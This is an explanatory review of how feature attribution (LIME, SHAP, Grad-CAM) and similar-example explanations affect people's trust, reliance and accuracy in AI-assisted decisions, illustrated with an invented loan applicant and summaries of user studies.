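# Feature attribution and similar-example explanations in AI-assisted decisions: effects on trust and accuracy

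## AI-assisted decisions and how trust and accuracy are measured

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's recommendation. For example, a loan officer might look at a credit forecast before lending, or a judge might look at a risk score before deciding on bail. The person makes the final decision because the AI is sometimes wrong, and designers often add an explanation to the recommendation to make its mistakes easier to catch. One common kind of explanation, feature attribution, shows how much each piece of information about the case contributed to the AI's recommendation. Another kind, the similar-example explanation, shows past cases that resemble the current one, along with the AI's predictions for them, the actual outcomes, or both.

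Researchers have often tested whether it helps people more to see which features counted or to see similar cases, and their results conflict. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting the forest cover of an area. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that work as finding that feature attribution helped people use the advice well and examples made no difference. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found roughly the reverse, that examples did more to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, put both kinds of explanation under "no effect". The results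 conflict partly because "help" can mean several things, and an explanation can improve one of them while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

### From a loan application to a recommendation

A model here is a computer program that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The items in the description, such as a loan applicant's income, years in the present job and existing debt, are called features. Developers build the model by running a learning procedure on past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The procedure adjusts the program until its predictions fit those outcomes reasonably well.

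In an invented example, a loan applicant has a stable job and some debt, and a model gives a 78% probability that she will repay. The model's prediction is "will repay", its confidence in that prediction is 78%, and the system recommends lending. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 78 of every 100 applicants with this score will repay, but the loan officer cannot tell from the score alone whether she will be one of them.

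An explanation gives the officer more information for judging the recommendation. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant's probability is 78%. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that debt usually weighs more heavily than age. Feature attribution can be global too, but the relevant experiments mostly use local explanations. For this applicant, a feature attribution might show that the job raised the probability and the debt lowered it. A similar-example explanation might show a few earlier applicants with comparable jobs and debts, and whether they repaid. With either type, the designer hopes the officer will accept sound recommendations and notice something odd in unsound ones.

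### Four outcomes

The model can be right or wrong about the applicant, and the officer can accept or reject the recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their analysis on the four combinations. For the loan they look like this:

| | Officer accepts the advice and lends | Officer rejects the advice and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: the applicant would repay | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
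| AI wrong: the applicant would default | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

Reliance is how often people's decisions follow the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and experimenters usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Many papers use "appropriate reliance" for behaviour that avoids both errors.

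The overall reliance rate is a poor measure of decision quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik et al., 2022) describes a case in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final decisions are all correct if they reject exactly the third of recommendations that is wrong, but their accuracy drops to 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

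For yes-or-no decisions, the definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues use lead to a simple formula. Accepting advice leaves the AI's answer as it stands, so only rejections can move the final accuracy away from the AI's own:

final accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases where the person rejects wrong advice − share of cases where the person rejects right advice

A person improves on the AI's accuracy only when their rejections of its recommendations fix more errors than they introduce. This is hard when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person who wrongly rejects a tenth of its right recommendations introduces nine errors, and must correct nine of the AI's ten errors just to match its accuracy.

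Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies that had credited explanations with better decisions, and found complementary performance in none of the studies they tabulated. In one of these studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as the people it advised, which left more room for each to correct the other. Person and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The explanations made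 people more likely to accept the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Accuracy can go up without anybody's judgement getting better. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often raises the score, including an explanation that merely sounds good. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The small gain is therefore not evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong, so careful studies report results for the two separately.

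### Trust as an attitude

Trust concerns what people think and feel, unlike the behaviour discussed so far. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, whose definitions later work still uses, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Reliance also depends on factors that have little to do with trust, such as saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

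Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire at the end of the session. It is easy to collect, and for years many studies treated a higher score as a good result. But a higher score is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify the trust. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew kept trusting its navigation system after it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. More trust would have helped the paper-mill operators they also describe, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

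The sensible aim is trust calibration, a match between people's trust in or reliance on the AI and how reliable it is. The match can hold overall or case by case. Suppose the loan model is right about three applicants in four, and an officer who knows this accepts three in four of its recommendations but chooses at random which to reject. The officer's reliance rate matches the model's reliability, but only 62.5% of the officer's decisions are correct, compared with 75% if the officer had accepted every recommendation. To do better than 75%, the officer has to tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong, and a local explanation is supposed to help with that.

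Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They left out any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how capable the system was.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their own decisions without making them more accurate. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and answered each one three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a written rationale. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, then changed little, to 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1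 to 5, barely changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

### A typical experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a similar design, and *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw 15 students one at a time, each as a table of grades, exams taken, family background and tuition debt, and decided whether the student was on course to graduate or likely to drop out. The students came from a real dataset, so the researchers knew whether each one had graduated or dropped out. This is an advantage over real lending, where a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

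Every case came with an AI prediction. The researchers had fixed these predictions beforehand so that eleven were right and four wrong, an accuracy of 73%. They randomly assigned some participants to see only the prediction and others to also see the three features that best supported it, highlighted in green or red. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and attitude to AI, so differences in their decisions can reasonably be attributed to what they saw. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct. At the end they completed a trust questionnaire, and their scores were only weakly related to how often they had followed the AI.

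Participants accepted about 73% of the recommendations and were right in 73% of cases, the same accuracy as the AI. By the formula above, the average participant rejected about four of the fifteen recommendations, roughly two wrong and two right. The useful and harmful rejections cancelled out, so there was no complementary performance.

Half of the groups had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure. It lets researchers distinguish the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. A loan officer who would have approved the applicant anyway has not relied on the AI by agreeing with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. From the rest, they calculate how often people who were initially wrong switched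 to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The procedure is somewhat less realistic, since many real users see the recommendation before forming their own view.

Realism is limited in other ways too. Of those 22 studies, 20 used lay participants, about 309 per study on average, and 7 simulated the AI as Spillner and colleagues did. In half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with participants' expertise or interests. A crowd worker loses nothing by misjudging an imaginary student, and may check the advice less carefully, or just differently, than a loan officer with a target to meet.

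What an experiment can show depends on its comparison group. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 100 people solved visual puzzles in five groups of 20. The group without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those shown an explanation or the AI's probabilities did not differ significantly from those shown only the prediction, though with 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Had the researchers compared an explanation only with no AI, they would have seen accuracy more than double and might have credited the explanation. By contrast, in the same team's study of law-school logic questions, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% with the prediction alone to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. That study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much the AI improved on unaided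 performance.

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see only the prediction may not be enough to show that the first group used what the explanation contained. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts in which one group saw the two most similar examples, another saw a heatmap of the words that influenced the prediction, and a third saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random. All three groups, including the one that saw random highlighting, did better than people without an explanation.

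## How feature attribution explains one prediction

A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. The score is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered the output. Interfaces usually show the scores as a bar chart or, for text, as highlighted words.

To score a feature, a method has to estimate what the model's output would be without it. Most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be, so a common solution is to fill the gap with values from other cases and average the outputs. Suppose the model for the invented loan applicant uses only two features, her job and her debt, and the averaging gives these results:

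| What the model receives about the applicant | Average predicted probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.60 |
| Job only | 0.80 |
| Debt only | 0.50 |
| Job and debt | 0.78 |

The model gives the average applicant 0.60 and this one 0.78. The two attribution scores should account for the difference of 0.18, but there is more than one way to calculate them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave in a simple way close to any one case, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME finds a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the case, in five steps:

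1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that a text missing one word counts for more than a text missing twenty.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.
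5. Use the coefficients of the simple model as the scores.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that makes the following total as small as possible:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over the altered copies z

- f is the model that LIME explains, and f(z) is its output for the copy z.
- G is the family of simple models allowed as explanations, such as weighted sums.
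- z′ lists which features of the original the copy keeps, with 1 for kept and 0 for removed.
- πₓ(z) is the closeness weight, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
- L is the loss, which is large when g imitates f badly near the case.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It can simply rule out any explanation with more than a set number of features.

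With two features, there are four versions of the loan applicant, and the averages in the table can serve as the model's outputs. If each removed feature halves a version's weight, the best-fitting sum is 0.564, plus 0.253 for the job, minus 0.047 for the debt. This totals about 0.77, slightly below the model's 0.78, because a plain sum cannot reproduce all four outputs. If each removed feature instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the job's score becomes 0.273 and the debt's −0.027. The debt now appears to matter little more than half as much, although the model and the applicant are unchanged, and users of an explanation rarely see how the versions were weighted.

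LIME also does badly when the model is highly nonlinear even in the area around the case being explained. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested attribution methods on artificial data where each feature's true contribution was known. On a linear task, LIME's ranking of the features correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect. On two nonlinear tasks, the correlation dropped to 0.36 and 0.23. SHAP, the other widely used method, scored 0.64 on the linear task and 0.51 and 0.47 on the nonlinear ones.

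### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

The calculation adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the output. If the job comes first, it raises the output from 0.60 to 0.80, a change of +0.20, and the debt then lowers it to 0.78, a change of −0.02. If the debt comes first, it lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10, and the job then raises it to 0.78, a change of +0.28. Neither order is more correct than the other, so SHAP averages them:

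job: (0.20 + 0.28) / 2 = +0.24

debt: (−0.10 − 0.02) / 2 = −0.06

The scores add up to 0.18, exactly the difference between 0.78 and 0.60. For any number of features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

F is the set of all features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when it receives only the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. This fraction is always one half when there are two features. The second bracket is the change in average output when feature i is added to S.

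Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores meet all three of the following conditions. First, the scores and the average output must add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third condition.

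The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 4 for two features to more than a billion for thirty, so software usually approximates the scores. One approximation method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with closeness weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

Another common shortcut is to treat the features as unrelated. To find the output for "job only", the software fills in debts from all applicants, even if people with stable jobs tend to owe different amounts than others. It could instead use debts only from applicants with similar jobs. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that the two choices generally give different scores when the features are related. Either choice can be justified, because there is more than one way to define the model's output when the debt is unknown.

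LIME and SHAP scores are in different units, so a LIME bar and a SHAP bar of equal length can mean different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that for a model that outputs a probability, a SHAP score is an amount of probability. In one common setting, LIME's score for a numerical feature is a slope, the change in output for a standard step in that feature.

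### Grad-CAM

A single pixel means little, so methods for images usually highlight regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, image models made of layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in a late layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where its pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM combines these grids into a saliency map, a heatmap over the image.

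Grad-CAM starts from the network's score for one class, say "cat", and calculates how much that score would change if each cell of each feature map changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. Averaging them over a feature map gives the map one weight, which is high if its pattern strongly raises the "cat" score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative value to zero. Software enlarges the result to the size of the picture and colours it.

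In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers the cat and the heatmap for "dog" covers the dog. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. A heatmap this coarse can show that the cat's region mattered, but not which aspect of the cat led the network to choose "tiger cat". Setting the negative values to zero also removes the evidence against the class, so the heatmap has no equivalent of the debt's −0.06.

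### What the scores do not show

The SHAP scores show the loan officer that the job raised this applicant's probability and that the debt lowered it by less. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models for which exactly calculated SHAP scores mislead people about which features mattered, and different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Even when the scores describe the model well, the officer still does not know whether a stable job deserves so much weight, how often the model is wrong about similar applicants, or what would cause this one to repay.

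Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that if a person already sees a model's prediction, an explanation calculated from the model alone cannot help them recognise the model's errors unless they know something about the task. Their example is an alien who sorts news articles by topic but knows no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters with sport. But it cannot judge whether the link makes sense, so it can do no better than accept the model's answer. The proof assumes that the prediction already makes the best use of everything the model contains.

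Katakam notes that when a model is wrong, an attribution explains the wrong output. The scores can therefore look normal even when the prediction is wrong. If the loan model overrates everyone with a stable job, its explanation of a bad loan looks just like its explanation of a good one.

The scores can also mislead readers about causes. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a measurement called G is high in people with diabetes, but it can also be raised by a separate factor, C, which has no effect on whether someone has diabetes. A high C still gets a negative score because it offers another explanation for a high G, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. This is sensible for prediction, but a reader could easily conclude that C protects against diabetes.

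A related mistake is to treat the sign of a score as advice about which way to change a feature. Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum and its features are treated as independent, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between this person's value and the average. Suppose debt has a negative weight and an applicant owes less than average. Her score for debt is positive, because two negatives multiply to a positive, yet borrowing more would lower her probability. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, without further assumptions, no rule for reading SHAP scores can guarantee better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls when a feature changes. Even a score of zero does not guarantee that the output stays the same. They recommend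 changing the feature and running the model again instead.

People sometimes draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an AI that assessed applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw SHAP scores and two other kinds of explanation, and generally understood what each one showed. When a question went beyond what the explanations showed, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions without noticing that information was missing. Access to more explanations did not reliably correct these assumptions. In a second study with 316 people, a chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to spot unsupported conclusions by pointing out what an explanation could not show and then supplying a suitable one.

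### Disagreeing with a weight

One way a user with some knowledge of the task can catch an error is to disagree with the scores. Chen and colleagues distinguish two grounds for disagreement. The model may have used a feature that should not matter, or it may have used a relevant feature in the wrong way, for example by treating more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend.

In an early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Ten students said they trusted the model. After LIME highlighted the image regions that led to each prediction, only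 three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

The students had found a real flaw in the model, but they could not identify its wrong predictions from that flaw alone. The ten pictures showed five wolves and five huskies, and four of the wolves and one of the huskies were in snow. A student who rejected every "wolf" prediction based on snow would therefore have corrected one error and introduced four.

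Users can also be wrong about a feature. Chen and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Crowd workers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular street, so a user who dismissed the word as irrelevant would discard good evidence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people agreed with predictions more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. They also agreed more often when the researchers had hidden what the features meant, which left them with no intuitions to apply.

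### Noticing that the weights nearly cancel

The other way needs less knowledge of the task. If the positive and negative scores are about equal in size, the case looks like a close call and the user may doubt the prediction. This is an example of an unreliability signal, which is something in an explanation that suggests the prediction may be wrong.

SHAP scores that nearly cancel are a weak sign that a case is a close call. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so near-cancellation shows only that the prediction is near the average, which for the loan model is a probability of about 0.60. The case is close only if that average happens to lie near the decision boundary, the point where the model's classification switches from "will repay" to "will default". An officer who can see the predicted probability can already tell how close the case is.

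Even a true close call is not a reason to reject the advice. Among applicants with an accurate 55% probability of repaying, the prediction "will repay" is wrong unusually often, for about 45% of them, but an officer who reversed all these predictions would be wrong for about 55%. The cancelling weights don't show which applicants will default, so they are useful only as a prompt to look for other evidence.

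In one task in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and some of the explanations they saw were LIME scores. The researchers flagged an explanation if the gap between its total positive and total negative weights was in the lowest quarter. Among the predictions shown with LIME scores, 20 of the 39 wrong ones had flagged explanations, compared with 13 of the 65 right ones, so a small gap gave some indication that a prediction was wrong.

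However, the researchers had deliberately included many errors, and on ordinary data the model was right 80.8% of the time. If the same rates held across 1,000 ordinary cases, about 98 wrong predictions and 162 right ones would be flagged. Rejecting every flagged prediction would correct 98 errors but introduce 162, and it would miss the other 94 errors. These figures are rough because the counts are small, but they would have to change a lot to make rejection worthwhile.

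Unflagged errors are a particular concern with overconfident models. The neural networks in Katakam's tests had an average confidence of about 94% when they were wrong, compared with 99% when they were right. Such confident errors lie far from the decision boundary, where the weights are unlikely to look balanced.

### Does seeing the scores change what people do?

In an experiment published in April 2026, SHAP scores made no significant difference to how often people relied on an AI. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, 2026) recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to estimate house prices. The houses came from an artificial dataset modelled on the Dutch market and had ten features each, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no explanation,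 SHAP scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Both kinds showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a lower price, one with a single set of changed values and the other with ranges of values.

Everyone went through three blocks:

- In the first 20 trials, they saw the house, the AI's predicted price and any explanation, and then estimated the true price.
- In the next 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The correct answers and any explanation followed.
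- In the last 30, they chose for each house whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. They saw neither the AI's prediction nor an explanation. Smaller errors improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

The researchers measured reliance as the share of houses in the last block that people delegated to the AI. When all ten features were visible, people who had seen SHAP scores did not rely on the AI significantly more or less than people who had seen no explanation. SHAP scores also did not significantly improve people's price estimates in the first block (p = 0.16) or their guesses about the AI's predictions in the second. Only the counterfactual ranges increased reliance, and that effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

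With about 59 people per group on average, the study could have missed a modest effect of SHAP scores. Its measure of reliance was also unusual, because people decided whether to use the AI before seeing its answer, based on what they had learned in the earlier blocks. The study therefore measured their general willingness to delegate and did not test whether SHAP scores on the screen would help someone reject a particular bad estimate. More delegation would probably have reduced errors in this task, since people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they let the AI decide.

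An earlier experiment did keep the explanation on the screen during the decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's advice alone, or with the advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attribution did not make decisions more accurate than the other kinds of AI help. People followed the advice significantly more often when the AI's stated confidence was high.

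## How similar examples explain one prediction

Past cases can show the loan officer how often the model has been wrong about applicants like this one, if the cases resemble the applicant in the right ways and the officer can see how they turned out. The scores for the job and the debt do not show this. Software searches stored cases for similar ones, and the designers' choices about that search largely determine what the officer can learn.

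### Finding the nearest cases

A basic search has four steps:

1. Describe every case as a list of numbers. A debt is already a number, and a category such as "self-employed" can become a column that holds 1 or 0.
2. Choose a way to measure the distance between two lists.
3. Calculate the distance from the present case to every stored case, and rank the stored cases by it.
4. Show the nearest few.

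A common measure of distance is

d(x, q) = √( Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − qᵢ)² ), summed over the features i

where q is the present case, x is a stored case and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary straight-line distance, also known as Euclidean distance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* used it to find the two nearest cases for each prediction.

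Suppose the loan applicant has been in her job for six years and owes $12,000, and the bank has three earlier applicants on file:

| Earlier applicant | Years in job | Debt | Distance in raw units | Distance after rescaling | Distance if debt has four times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | $13,000 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| B | 5 | $10,000 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| C | 4 | $12,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

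In raw units, C is closest by far, only because debts are in the thousands and so count for much more than years in the job. Software therefore usually divides each feature by its typical spread, here four years and $8,000, which makes A and B the two nearest. If debt then gets four times the weight of years in the job, C is closer than B.

Suppose A and B defaulted and C repaid. With equal weights, the officer sees two defaults, but with more weight on debt, the officer sees one default and one repayment. Both displays are accurate, and the officer cannot tell that a different weight would have produced a different pair.

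### Distance in the model's own representation

The distances in the table don't depend on the model, so two applicants can be close even if the model treats them very differently. Raw distance can also mislead for photographs, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison may match a cat on grass with a dog on grass.

The alternative is to measure distance inside the model. Each layer of a neural network turns a case into a new list of numbers, and the network calculates its prediction from the last list. The network has learned to treat cases with similar last lists alike.

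Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues tested 14 measures of closeness in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). To check whether each measure depends on the model, they ranked the stored cases with a trained network and again with an untrained one whose internal settings were random. Distance in the network's last layer passed, but distance on raw features failed because it gives the same ranking both times.

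They also checked how often the nearest stored case belonged to the class the model had predicted. On average, it did 61.5% of the time with raw Euclidean distance and 88.0% with distance in the last layer. The best measure, which reached 99.6%, calculates how the network's internal settings would shift if the network learned from each case, and treats two cases as close when the shifts point in the same direction.

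Hanawa and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement that a similar example belong to the predicted class. If a system justifies the answer "cat" with a similar picture of a dog, users may reject a good prediction. But the requirement makes it harder for a loan officer to find errors. The class of a stored loan is its true outcome, so for every "will repay" prediction, a measure that always met the requirement would select only applicants who repaid. The officer would not see A and B, who defaulted.

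### Twin systems

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) pairs a neural network with a separate search program that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the search program explains them by finding similar cases, using weights from the network. The search program is a simple form of case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones and reusing or adapting their solutions. A survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), found 21 such pairings, the earliest from 1999.

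Some of the early twins gave each feature a single weight for the whole dataset. One method set the feature to zero in every case and measured how much the network's predictions changed. A single weight doesn't capture a feature that matters in some cases and hardly at all in others. Later work calculated separate weights for each case, and one version did this by fitting a simple local model, much as LIME does.

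Kenny and Keane's own method goes further and measures distance between attribution scores instead of between features. In a model that is just a weighted sum, the contribution of feature i is

cᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ

A neural network's weights don't show each feature's contribution as directly, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with attribution methods that trace the output back through the layers. DeepLIFT performed best. Two applicants are close if the same features pushed the network's output in the same direction by similar amounts. If the present applicant scores +0.24 for her job and −0.06 for her debt, an earlier applicant with +0.22 and −0.05 would be a near neighbour. Feature attribution and similar examples are therefore less separate than experiments comparing them might suggest, because a designer can use the scores to choose the examples without showing the scores.

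To test the method, Kenny and Keane had the search program predict from the nearest cases and counted how often its predictions matched the network's. Across seven tabular datasets, average agreement rose from 91.1% with unweighted features to 99.0% with DeepLIFT contributions. On one of the seven, a credit default dataset, it rose from 97.1% to 99.0%. The difference was larger for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, where agreement rose from 78.3% using distance between the network's internal numbers to almost 100% using distance between contributions.

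Kenny and Keane calculated those figures after removing every stored case that the network had misclassified, so that they could compare the weighting methods cleanly. The methods ranked in much the same order when Kenny and Keane left those cases in. A working system would have to keep the misclassified cases, because a loan officer needs to see them.

High agreement also shows only that the search program imitates the network well, and its examples may still not help people. Keane and Kenny (2019) reported in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* that fewer than 1% of papers on case-based explanation included a controlled study with users.

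One of Kenny and Keane's illustrations suggests how examples could help. Their network misclassified a handwritten "6" as a "0". The three nearest neighbours were all labelled "0" but looked like sixes, so anyone could see that the answer was wrong and where the mistake came from. Errors are harder for the loan officer to spot, because nobody can tell by looking at an application whether the applicant will default.

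### Neighbours that people can recognise

Pictures that are close together in a network's representation may not look similar to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, using a network that told butterflies from moths with 97.5% accuracy. Crowd workers saw a picture with one example butterfly and one example moth, and decided which it was without seeing the network's prediction. They were right 60.5% of the time when the examples were the nearest of each kind in the network's representation, and 77.5% of the time when the examples were chosen at random.

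Liu and colleagues then collected 4,000 judgements from 80 people about which of two pictures looked more like a third, and trained a network on both these judgements and the correct labels. Workers shown examples from this network reached 95.3% accuracy. On chest X-rays, people with no medical training identified pneumonia with 63.8% accuracy using the ordinary network's neighbours, 65.9% using random examples and 79.1% using examples from the new type of network.

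Liu and colleagues advise against using the accurate network for predictions and a second one, trained only on human judgements, to pick the examples, although this would have been simpler. The examples would look convincing but have no connection to how the first network reached its answer, so they would not justify it. In their own experiment, the workers never saw a prediction. The results therefore show that well-chosen examples help people classify pictures, but do not show whether they would help anyone catch a wrong recommendation.

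### Prototypes and contrasting pairs

Some explanations use prototypes, which are examples typical of a whole class, rather than nearest neighbours. A prototype of a reliable borrower might have fifteen years in the same job and no debt. It can show the officer what the model associates with repayment. But the same prototype can accompany every "will repay" prediction, so it gives no information about how the model performs on applicants like this one.

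*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes a method that chooses examples that are both similar to the case and representative of their class. In its user study, non-experts rated how correct the model's classifications were. Wrong classifications received an average rating of 2.49 with these examples and 2.83 with plain nearest neighbours, while correct ones received 4.33 and 4.35. The method therefore made people more suspicious of wrong classifications but not of correct ones, as trust calibration requires. However, the difference is about a third of a point, and giving a low rating is easier than overruling a recommendation.

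A contrasting pair consists of the nearest case from each class, like the butterfly and the moth. For the loan, the pair is the most similar applicant who repaid and the most similar one who defaulted. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) call the closest case in the other class the "nearest unlike neighbour". A pair draws attention to what separates the two outcomes. But it always contains one of each outcome, whether one in fifty nearby applicants defaulted or one in two, so the officer cannot use it to judge how risky similar applicants are.

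Designers can also choose a pair of examples that favors the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues tried showing the nearest example from the class the model predicted and the farthest from the other class. With the ordinary network's examples, people's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.5%. This worked because the network was nearly always right. When it is wrong, the same method makes the wrong answer look like the obvious match, and Liu and colleagues recommend against using it in practice.

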